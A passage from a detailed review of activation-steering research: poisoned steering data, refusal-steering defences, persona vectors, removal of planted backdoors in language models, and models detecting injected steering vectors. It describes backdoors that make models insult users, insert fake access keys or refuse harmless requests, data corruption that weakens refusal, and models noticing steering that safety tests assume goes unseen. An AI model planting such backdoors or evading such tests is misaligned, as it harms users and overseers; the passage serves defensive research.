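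| Share of bad pairs | Length left, random text | Length left, swapped texts | Cosine similarity to v, other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, found much the same pattern in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They tested six behaviours, including power-seeking and survival instinct, and built each vector from 800 pairs. Steering mostly kept working until 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Random text did little harm even above that level, and swapping the texts within pairs mainly shortened the vector, which a user can offset by raising the strength. Examples of another behaviour did the most damage because they changed the vector's direction, and in most cases they also made the model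 show that behaviour. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so such a test wouldn't reveal the problem.

Anderson and colleagues then replaced the ordinary mean with robust estimators, which are averages designed to limit the influence of outliers. The Lee-Valiant estimator worked best. It uses the ordinary mean to locate the centre of the data, then averages again with less weight on points far from that centre. As a simplified example, the ordinary mean of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 is 3. If the 11 counts a tenth as much as each of the others, the mean is 5.1/4.1, or about 1.24.

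When up to 30% of the pairs were random or swapped, vectors from the Lee-Valiant estimator steered nearly as well as vectors from clean data. The estimator also largely kept out an added behaviour whose vector pointed roughly opposite to the intended one. Anderson and colleagues tried other estimators, but these mostly gave the same results as the ordinary mean, and one method for finding and deleting outliers often found none. The researchers suggest that activations don't follow the bell-shaped distribution these methods assume. Using ten times as many examples made no meaningful difference.

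The Lee-Valiant estimator becomes unreliable when the unwanted behaviour resembles the intended one. The vectors for wealth-seeking and power-seeking, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.77. When Anderson and colleagues added power-seeking examples to the wealth-seeking set, the estimator treated good examples as outliers, and the resulting vector pointed more towards power-seeking than the ordinary mean did. For other similar behaviours, the estimator usually reduced the unwanted behaviour but sometimes weakened the intended one too. Mixing in examples of a similar behaviour is also hard to notice, because the intended behaviour weakens only a little and sometimes becomes stronger.

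Robust averaging probably wouldn't have stopped the June attack, though neither study tested this. The method depends on most of the examples being sound. The attack made small changes to more than half of the texts, so there may have been no clear outliers.

### Checks worth making

If the advertised behaviour is easy to describe, the safest option is for users to write their own examples instead of using the supplier's. The clean vectors in the June study needed only 20 prompts, each with and without an instruction, so a user who can run the model can compute the vector from 40 short texts. If the examples have to come from many contributors or an automatic process, the Lee-Valiant estimator is a sensible replacement for the ordinary mean.

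When a user can't rebuild a vector, the next best step is to project out the refusal direction and then test the cleaned vector on harmful requests, at the strength and layer where it will run. Running the same requests without the vector gives a baseline. The test needs more than a handful of requests, because the least effective corrupted vectors in the June study got the model to comply with only about 20% of them. If each request had that chance of succeeding, the model would refuse every request in about a third of five-request tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but in only about 1% of 20-request tests.

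A user needs to check the file format before running these tests, because files in some formats can run code while they load. The tests also detect only weakened refusal. To find a hidden preference for a brand, for example, a user has to compare steered and unsteered answers to questions where that preference would matter.

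## Can a defender steer a running model towards safer behaviour?

Adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but it usually makes the model refuse most harmless ones too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues measured this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), testing seven open models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, the vector raised refusals of harmful requests from 19% to 98%, and refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 92%. With steering, Qwen 1.5 refused to name two countries that use the euro.

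No constant vector can avoid this problem, so the strength has to depend on the activation x:

x → x + λ g(x) r

Here r is the refusal vector, λ is the overall strength, and g(x) should be close to 0 for harmless requests and close to 1 for harmful ones. Conditional activation steering sets g(x) to either 0 or 1. AlphaSteer makes it a linear function of x, and dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) makes it a probability.

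### Steering only when a detector fires

Lee and colleagues' conditional method uses two vectors. The behaviour vector makes the model refuse, and is computed from harmless instructions paired with either refusing or compliant openings. The condition vector is used to detect harmful prompts, and is computed from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. Both are first principal components rather than mean differences.

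For each prompt, the program projects the activation at one layer onto c and computes the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection. For x = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. The actual method also applies a squashing function to the projection. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold, the program adds the behaviour vector throughout the answer.

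An automatic search over the training prompts chooses the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, the program steers when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. It checks only the prompt, so it can't react to harmful content that first appears in the answer.

The table shows refusal rates in per cent for four of the seven models:

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, constant vector | Harmful, with detector | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, constant vector | Harmless, with detector |
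|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 92 | 2 |
| Zephyr Beta | 36 | 99 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 7 |
| Danube 3 | 46 | 77 | 70 | 1 | 46 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 81 | 3 |

With the detector, all seven models refused at most 7% of harmless requests. But in six of them, the detector also let through some harmful requests that the constant vector would have stopped, which lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 7 to 16 percentage points.

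These results are similar to those of models trained for safety. Llama 3.1 8B refused 76% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones, and Llama 2 13B refused 88% and 3%. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because Lee and colleagues built the condition vector from variations on the test's 45 categories of harm, whereas the Llama developers may have defined harm differently.

A developer can also reverse the condition, for example to make a health assistant refuse everything except health questions. This worked even for kinds of request that were not in the training prompts. It worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others, and in most categories it restricted the model more effectively than a written instruction.

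### Leaving harmless activations alone

A detector with a fixed threshold can fail badly on unfamiliar prompts. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that three models with conditional steering solved none of the problems in two mathematics tests. They believe the detector misclassified the problems as harmful requests. Poor settings may partly explain the result, since Lee and colleagues warn that the method is highly sensitive to its settings.

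AlphaSteer replaces the threshold with a constraint. It first collects activations for many harmless prompts and finds the directions along which these activations have almost no component. To do this, it computes the eigenvectors of H Hᵀ, where each column of H is one harmless activation, and keeps those with the smallest eigenvalues. By default, it keeps 60% of all directions. Linear regression then finds a matrix Δ that responds only to these directions and satisfies, as nearly as possible,

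Δx = 0 for harmless prompts and Δx = r for harmful prompts

AlphaSteer adds λΔx to the activation. Every harmful prompt has the same target vector r, so the solution always has the form Δ = r aᵀ, where a is a vector. The added vector is therefore λ(a·x)r, a refusal vector whose strength depends on the dot product a·x.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, harmless prompts give (2, 0) and (5, 0), and a harmful one gives (3, 2). To leave the harmless activations unchanged, the first entry of a must be 0. With a = (0, 0.5), the dot product of a and the activation is 0 for both harmless prompts and 1 for the harmful one. A disguised harmful request at (4, 0.4) would receive a fifth of the refusal vector, and one at (4, 0) would receive none.

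Sheng and colleagues tested the method on seven kinds of jailbreak, on harmless questions that sound dangerous (from a benchmark called XSTest) and on GSM8K's word problems. They compared it with Circuit Breaker, a defence that fine-tunes the model with a LoRA adapter. All figures are percentages, and higher is better:

| Model | Method | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless questions answered | GSM8K |
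|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21 | 97 | 96 |
| | Constant refusal vector | 100 | 72 | 1 |
| | Conditional steering | 67 | 94 | 0 |
| | Circuit Breaker | 87 | 73 | 17 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25 | 82 | 79 |
| | Constant refusal vector | 99 | 6 | 0 |
| | Conditional steering | 73 | 76 | 0 |
| | Circuit Breaker | 70 | 82 | 73 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98 | 79 | 79 |

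AlphaSteer blocked nearly as many jailbreaks as the constant vector and lowered scores on harmless questions by at most three points. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, it stopped only 63% of the jailbreaks that write requests in a cipher. The constant vector stopped all of these, so the refusal vector itself works on them. AlphaSteer's dot product was probably too small for some enciphered requests.

Sheng and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. An attacker who knew about AlphaSteer could search for wording that keeps a·x close to zero, but none of the seven jailbreaks was designed to do this.

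### Scaling the strength for each token

Conditional steering makes one decision for a whole prompt, although a text can be harmless in one place and toxic in another. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, calculate a separate strength for every token at every steered layer:

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b))

This is a logistic classifier, which estimates the probability that an activation comes from unwanted text. A token with g(x) = 0.9 receives nine times as much of the steering vector as one with 0.1. If the classifier learns nothing useful, g(x) stays near 0.5 and the result is roughly ordinary steering at half strength. FairSteer's classifier only switches its vector on or off.

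The classifier needs very little data. In the main experiment, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. A classifier can separate two groups by chance when it has so few examples and thousands of numbers in each activation, so they reduced each activation to five principal components. They criticise AlphaSteer for learning a full matrix, which could overfit a small dataset. With a single refusal vector as the target, that matrix reduces to the list a, which still has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, far more than five.

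For Qwen2.5-7B, a constant vector lowered the toxicity score of the model's continuations from 29.4% to 14.2%, and scaling the same vector lowered it to 9.8%. Both methods reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 74.2% to 73.0%. Conditional steering lowered toxicity to 11.1% and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, so it doesn't always damage unrelated abilities, although it did in Sheng and colleagues' mathematics tests. AlphaSteer lowered toxicity to 16.3%.

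The comparison tested each method at the strength that gave the lowest toxicity on the test prompts while keeping lost ability within fixed limits. It measured the effect on harmless text by MMLU scores and by how well the model predicted Wikipedia sentences, but it didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. AlphaSteer was designed to cause refusal, so a poor result on toxicity doesn't contradict its results on jailbreaks.

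A smaller experiment shows the effect on harmless text more directly. The researchers steered a model away from bananas, then gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. The model changed the subject to computer programming with the constant vector, but continued the story with the scaled vector, even at twice the overall strength.

### Persona vectors

Steering can also target a model's character. Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, represent traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They are mean-difference vectors. A developer can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

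The simplest use of a persona vector is monitoring. At each point in a conversation, the developer scales the vector to length one and computes its dot product with the activation. A rising value suggests that the model is moving towards the trait. Monitoring doesn't change the activations, so it can't make the answers worse. It will cause false alarms, though, if the vector also detects something other than the trait.

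A developer can also subtract the vector while the model runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests this as a possible remedy when fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted trait. But the trait remains in the weights, so the developer has to keep subtracting the vector for as long as the model is in use. This also affects conversations where the trait would never have appeared.

Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. It may seem strange to push a model towards a trait one wants to avoid, but the push can keep the weights from learning it. Suppose the training data favour a shift of 3v along the persona vector v. The weights supply a shift of wv and the developer adds αv, so in a simplified model the training error is

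(w + α − 3)²

Training changes only w, and the error is lowest when w = 3 − α. Without the added vector, w rises from 0 to 3 and the model acquires the trait. With α = 3, the error is already zero, so w stays at 0. When the developer removes αv, the model behaves as it did before training. If α is 2, w ends at 1 and the model acquires a third of the trait. If α is 5, w ends at −2 and the finished model is biased against the trait.

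In real training, the trait may depend on the input. A constant vector can then supply only the average shift, and the weights may still learn the rest. The vector may also supply useful behaviour that the model should learn. For example, if it makes answers more detailed as well as more sycophantic, the model may fail to learn the extra detail that the training data were meant to teach. To measure the side effects of preventative steering, a developer therefore has to test how well the model learned its intended task, as well as its general knowledge.

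*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a later method that uses ten persona vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension. A developer can combine them to control several traits at once. Another method uses a single "assistant axis" to measure how closely a model keeps to its trained character, and corrects the model if it drifts, which can happen in long or emotional conversations.

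It is unclear how well any of these defences would work in a commercial service. According to The Decoder, Anthropic tested persona vectors on open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The studies of refusal and toxicity also used open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on benchmarks rather than with real users.

### Side effects on other safety behaviours

A vector that improves one safety behaviour can make another worse. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested for this with 17 datasets on subjects such as harmful requests, social bias, hallucination, sycophancy and political views. They steered three models towards one goal at a time and measured the changes in everything else. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

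√(average of the squared changes in the other scores)

If one of four other scores changes by 20 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is √(400/4) = 10. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and makes an improvement count as much as a decline.

Social behaviours such as sycophancy, along with moral and political judgements, changed most. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than two points on average. A developer who tests only reasoning would therefore miss most of the side effects.

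The size of the side effects depended on the goal. When Siu and colleagues reduced social bias by projecting out a mean-difference direction, the improvement was five to seven times as large as the entanglement, their measure of side effects. The same method used against hallucination gave an improvement at most half as large as the entanglement, and Gemma 2 2B hallucinated more. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political leaning unpredictably, to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B.

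Adding a detector didn't always help. In one test, Siu and colleagues used conditional steering to stop Llama 3.1 8B from contradicting the text it had been given. The model became partly jailbroken, much more biased and less moral, and the researchers don't explain why. A detector limits which prompts receive the vector, but it doesn't change how the vector affects the model's responses to those prompts. It may also be triggered by prompts outside its intended subject.

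### Safe on ordinary requests, weaker against jailbreaks

Developers also use steering to correct excessive caution, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector also made models answer many openly harmful requests, a failure that an ordinary safety test would reveal. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) found that their steered models mostly passed such a test but had become easier to jailbreak.

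They tried five steering methods on four models. The training examples included harmful requests with refusals, so that the vectors would preserve proper refusals. For the final test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the results for mean-difference vectors, in per cent, before and after steering:

| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Safe answers to harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
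|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Safety against jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of method and model. The models mostly kept their general knowledge and arithmetic ability, so the usual tests of ability would not have revealed the problem. One of the five methods makes the steering vector exactly perpendicular to a direction for proper refusals, but it still lowered safety against jailbreaks by 9 to 25 percentage points.

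Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in Qwen's activations. They plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than those without one did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt.

The ordinary test can miss this. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses whenever an internal danger score exceeds 1. A plain harmful request scores 3, the question about the prop knife scores 1.3, and a jailbroken request that the model still recognises as dangerous scores 1.2. If steering lowers every score by 0.5, the model answers the question about the knife, as intended, and still refuses the plain harmful request. But the jailbroken request now scores 0.7, so the model answers it too.

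The same pattern appeared when Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce hallucination. They steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models did so and could still answer questions without a document, but irrelevant or misleading documents also misled them more often.

One possible remedy is to include jailbreak prompts when choosing the vector or its strength. Goyal and Daumé cite Sheng and colleagues' work as an example, but warn that this approach may not protect against new kinds of attack. AlphaSteer's high scores on seven known jailbreaks therefore don't show how it would perform against jailbreaks it wasn't tested on.

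## Can a planted backdoor be removed as a direction?

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can often disable the backdoor by projecting one direction out of the model's weights. In language models, this direction can overlap with refusal, so removing it carelessly makes the model comply with harmful requests more often. It is also unclear whether disabling one trigger stops other inputs from setting off the same behaviour.

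### The direction a trigger leaves

If a trigger shifts a model's activations in much the same direction for every input, a defender can estimate the shift as a mean-difference vector. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, tested this in image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. They computed the vector from activations for the same images with and without the trigger. Adding it to the activations for clean images made the models choose the attacker's label 94% of the time on average.

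They then projected the direction out of the weights, as Arditi and colleagues had done with refusal. Across 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models classified only 65% of the triggered images correctly, perhaps partly because the trigger distorts the image.

A defender can also leave the weights alone and subtract the vector while the model runs. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) tested this in other image classifiers and found that the best layer for the subtraction depended on the attack. In over half of the tests, subtracting at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within 1% of accuracy on clean ones.

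### Removing the backdoor but keeping refusal

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) applied weight projection to language models. Its method, NEEDLE, runs the backdoored model on 100 prompts with and without the trigger, and averages the activations over each answer. It then takes the difference between the averages with and without the trigger, removes the component along the average without the trigger, and rescales the result to length one to get the backdoor direction b.

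NEEDLE also estimates four refusal directions at right angles to one another. The main one is the mean difference between refusals and compliant answers to harmful prompts. The other three capture the largest variations among individual pairs of answers. The refusal subspace consists of all linear combinations of these four directions.

Let y be the vector that attention or an MLP adds to the residual stream, and u the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace. NEEDLE changes the weights so that y becomes

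y − (b·y / ‖u‖²) u

This removes the component along b. Because u is at right angles to every refusal direction, the components along those directions stay the same. For example, suppose there is only one refusal direction, r = (1, 0), and b = (0.6, 0.8), so u = (0, 0.8):

| Edit | Vector added | Component along b | Component along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| b projected out | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
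| NEEDLE | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2 |

Plain projection removes more than half of the refusal component here, while NEEDLE preserves that component by changing the second number more. The more b overlaps with refusal, the shorter u becomes and the larger the change must be. If b lay entirely within the refusal subspace, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes the input to later layers, which can disturb their refusal components. After editing a layer, NEEDLE fits a small linear correction to the MLP's output matrix to restore those components. It doesn't need gradient training, a clean copy of the model or the original training data.

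### How well does the edit work?

Kim and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a fake access key into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by an odd word and the other by a sentence giving the year.

They compared NEEDLE with four defences that fine-tune the model. Clean fine-tuning uses 100 ordinary examples, and overwrite fine-tuning uses the same examples with the trigger inserted. CROW trains the model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions in consecutive layers. BD-VAX trains clean and deliberately backdoored copies of the model to find suspicious parts of the network. The table gives averages over six backdoors per model. Ability is the relative change in benchmark scores, and harm is the change in the share of harmful answers to 749 harmful prompts.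 Both changes are relative to the backdoored model.

| Model | Defence | Attack success (%) | Ability (%) | Harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 99.5 | – | – |
| | NEEDLE | 1.7 | −0.5 | +4.0 |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 69.3 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| | Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.4 | +0.7 | +6.0 |
| | CROW | 5.0 | −14.8 | +19.8 |
| | BD-VAX | 37.6 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| Qwen | None | 99.1 | – | – |
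| | NEEDLE | 5.0 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| | Clean fine-tuning | 65.4 | +2.0 | −2.4 |
| | Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.6 | +1.9 | +3.4 |
| | CROW | 63.3 | −4.5 | +3.6 |
| | BD-VAX | 27.8 | +3.9 | +1.4 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate in both models. It also changed the next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts much less than the other defences. In a further test with the insult backdoor, it lowered attack success from 100% to 0.5% in Gemma 3 12B. It also worked on 4-billion-parameter models that had been backdoored by training all their weights, which suggests that a backdoor can lie mostly along one direction even when training could have spread it more widely.

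NEEDLE's advantage is less clear against overwrite fine-tuning, which is the fairest comparison because it also requires the trigger. For the insult and refusal backdoors, overwrite fine-tuning reduced attack success to at most 1%, and it beat NEEDLE in seven of the eight cases. Its average attack success rate is high because 84 to 92% of attacks still worked for the fake-key backdoors. Those backdoors act only on coding requests. Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts for them, but the fine-tuning examples came from a general set of instructions. Overwrite fine-tuning might also have done much better with coding prompts.

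NEEDLE did better on safety when the backdoor caused refusals, raising the share of harmful answers by 2 to 9 points, compared with 12 to 19 for overwrite fine-tuning. Part of these increases may be a return to normal, because a backdoor that causes refusals can also suppress harmful answers. Refusal backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with up to 15.5% of attacks still succeeding.

Qwen's average improvement in safety comes from a single backdoor, for which the share of harmful answers fell by 28.5 points. For the other five backdoors, the share rose by an average of 1.2 points. The backdoored models are also a poor baseline for judging safety. Those with insult backdoors gave harmful answers to 37 to 64% of the harmful prompts before any defence was applied, compared with 23 to 25% for those with fake-key backdoors. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, similarly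 reports that poisoned models become broadly easier to jailbreak. NEEDLE preserves the refusal behaviour that remains, but it isn't designed to restore what the poisoning damaged.

### Why removing a backdoor can weaken refusal

When Kim and colleagues projected out Gemma's insult direction without protecting refusal, the share of harmful answers rose by 14.0 points. Preserving only the main refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The full NEEDLE method, which preserves all four refusal directions, reduced it to 5.8 points. In Qwen, plain removal raised the share by 12.8 points and NEEDLE raised it by 4.0.

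The reason appears to be that the backdoor direction overlaps with refusal in ways the main refusal direction doesn't capture. The table shows the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and either the main refusal direction or the closest vector in the four-dimensional subspace:

| Backdoor behaviour | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, subspace | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
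| Insults | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Fake key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Squaring a cosine similarity gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along a direction. For insults in Gemma, the main refusal direction accounts for about 1% and the whole subspace for 16%, so nearly all of the vector's overlap with the subspace lies outside the main direction. For the refusal backdoors, more than half of the overlap lies along the main direction, which is unsurprising because the planted behaviour is itself a refusal.

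The three additional directions also seem to affect refusal, which is consistent with earlier findings that several directions can control it. Removing only these three at one layer of Gemma lowered refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 27%. Random changes of the same size left the rate between 64% and 74%.

Geometric overlap alone would be weak evidence, because activations vary more along some directions than others, which can make two unrelated vectors overlap. The rise in harmful answers is more convincing, but Kim and colleagues measured how plain removal affects safety only for the insult backdoor with the odd-word trigger. The fake-key direction overlaps much less with refusal, so refusal may need little protection when that direction is removed.

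Other backdoors also use parts of the model that serve its normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies triggers that make a model switch languages. It compares the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that matter most for the normal output language. Depending on the comparison, about three to six heads were on both lists. Disabling the shared heads to remove such a backdoor might therefore also damage the model's ability to write in that language.

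### What if the trigger is unknown?

NEEDLE requires the defender to know the trigger and how to insert it into a prompt. Without this knowledge, the defender can't generate the triggered answers needed to estimate the direction. An unsupervised search for steering vectors may reveal a hidden behaviour, but it doesn't identify the trigger.

*ToxScreen* tested four ways of recovering a trigger. One ranks a list of candidate strings by how often each produces the attacker's behaviour. This method found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, it can find only triggers on the list, and the defender has to know which behaviour to look for.

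The other three methods used gradients to construct a string, and none recovered the trigger. They instead found general adversarial suffixes that jailbreak the model. Some adversarial suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, so a defender who mistook one for the trigger might estimate that direction and project it out, which would weaken refusal and leave the backdoor in place.

Some backdoors have no fixed string to recover. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure, and others that need several triggers at once. A defender who recognised the style or topic could still write examples and estimate a direction from them, but a list of strings wouldn't reveal that style or topic.

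### Can other inputs still reach the backdoor?

A defender may find one trigger while others still work. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that backdoor training creates a region of activation space that leads to the attacker's label, and that many different inputs can reach it. A defence that breaks only the link between the original trigger and this region leaves a latent backdoor.

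They tested this in small image classifiers by searching for alternative triggers. For each image, the search made small changes to the pixels to maximise

log P(attacker's label) + β (activation · backdoor direction)

where β sets how strongly the search favours activations that point along the backdoor direction. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, where guessing would produce the attacker's label about 10% of the time. After one published defence, the original triggers succeeded 9 to 21% of the time and the alternatives 74 to 87%. After another, the figures were 8 to 10% and 63 to 85%. The paper's introduction puts the alternatives above 90%, which is higher than any of these results.

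These alternative triggers may not all use the backdoor. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can make many ordinary classifiers mislabel an image, and Abad and colleagues don't report running their search on clean models. Before any defence was applied, a standard attack that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded at least 97% of the time against three of their four CIFAR-10 backdoors. An attacker would also have to compute an alternative trigger separately for each image, but could reuse a simple planted trigger, such as a small white square, on any image.

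None of the defences in this study tried to remove the backdoor direction from the weights, so the results don't show that such an edit would fail. Abad and colleagues recommend defences that act on the backdoor's internal representation. NEEDLE does this, but Kim and colleagues tested the edited models only with the original triggers. A next test could search for other prompts that still produce the insult or the fake key.

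The evidence for a backdoor direction carries over well from image models to language models, since projecting the direction out of the weights worked in both. The evidence for alternative triggers carries over less well, because an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts but has to build a text prompt from whole tokens. A language model also has to write a particular text, whereas an image classifier only has to choose one of a few labels. The gradient searches in *ToxScreen* show that unusual strings can cause jailbreaks, but not that they can set off the planted behaviour.

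*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) studied backdoors in language models trained to forget certain material and found that slightly reworded or abbreviated triggers still worked, though success depended strongly on the trigger's position. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that multiple triggers can coexist in one model without making one another less effective, so a defender who finds one can't assume that there are no others.

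However, removing one backdoor sometimes disables others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in six models. They trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time by inserting it into ordinary text and keeping the normal continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the one for French. Training on ordinary text without triggers had no such effect. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, and the insult in Kim and colleagues' tests is also a fixed sentence.

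Bouger and colleagues found that this transfer was more likely when removing two backdoors changed the same parts of the model by similar amounts. Their measure doesn't compare the directions of the changes, so the backdoors may not share a direction. Each trigger also consisted of three unusual words, and most of the backdoors were planted together. An attacker's backdoor might have less in common with one a defender knows about. Bouger and colleagues still suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar strategy.

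## Can a model notice or resist being steered?

Later layers receive the activations that a steering vector has altered, so a model could in principle report the change. Some models occasionally do, and fine-tuning can make them do so reliably, but models fine-tuned this way became easier to steer. Training aimed directly at preserving refusal has worked better, though mostly against attacks that remove a direction from the weights. Detection also matters to developers because some of their safety tests rely on the model not detecting that it is being steered.

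### Anthropic's tests on Claude

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request about other words. He counted a report only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the concept, because a model that had started writing about bread could infer the steering from its own text.

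Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way up the model. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so their false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Random vectors were harder to notice. They had to be as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 of 100.

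The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the vector. He describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

### Could the vector simply make the model say yes?

A vector that made "Yes" a more likely answer to any question would also make a model report injected thoughts. To check for this, one can measure how much the vector raises the score of "Yes" relative to "No", both for the question about injected thoughts and for an unrelated question such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" If the rise is the same for both, the model has shown no sign of detecting the vector. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift toward "Yes" explained the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

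In Lindsey's own control, "yes" answers to unrelated questions did not increase. But he counted answers, and the score for "yes" can rise without changing the answer. The small model may also lack an ability that larger ones have.

Better evidence against the simple explanation comes from Gemma 3 27B. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model noticed fairly often, and steered it with the difference between their vectors, using both A − B and B − A. If a single direction controlled the answer, these would push it opposite ways, so at most one could trigger a report. Both triggered reports in 23% of 1,000 pairs.

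Macar and colleagues traced the reports to features in the later MLPs that normally make the answer "No" more likely. An injected vector activates many other features, which together suppress the "No" features. When they reset the "No" features to their unsteered level, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

The ability to detect steering seems to come from direct preference optimisation, a stage of training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. OLMo 3.1 32B could tell steered prompts from unsteered ones after this stage, but not as a base model or after fine-tuning on example answers.

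Models may also notice more than they report by default. Projecting the refusal direction out of Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues also trained a single bias vector to improve the reports. It raised detection of other vectors by 75 percentage points on 100 concepts that weren't in its training data, with no false alarms.

Information in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the vector only during an earlier turn, so Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had to rely on what its attention layers had stored. According to Macar and colleagues, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt explained how introspection might work.

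### Training models to report steering

For *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models with LoRA adapters to say whether someone had injected a vector and which concept it represented. They used mean-difference vectors for 500 concepts, and included unsteered prompts and random vectors to discourage false alarms. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. For five of the models, they also measured how often a vector could make the model give a chosen wrong answer to a factual question. All figures are percentages:

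| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Concept named | Wrong-answer steering before | Wrong-answer steering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
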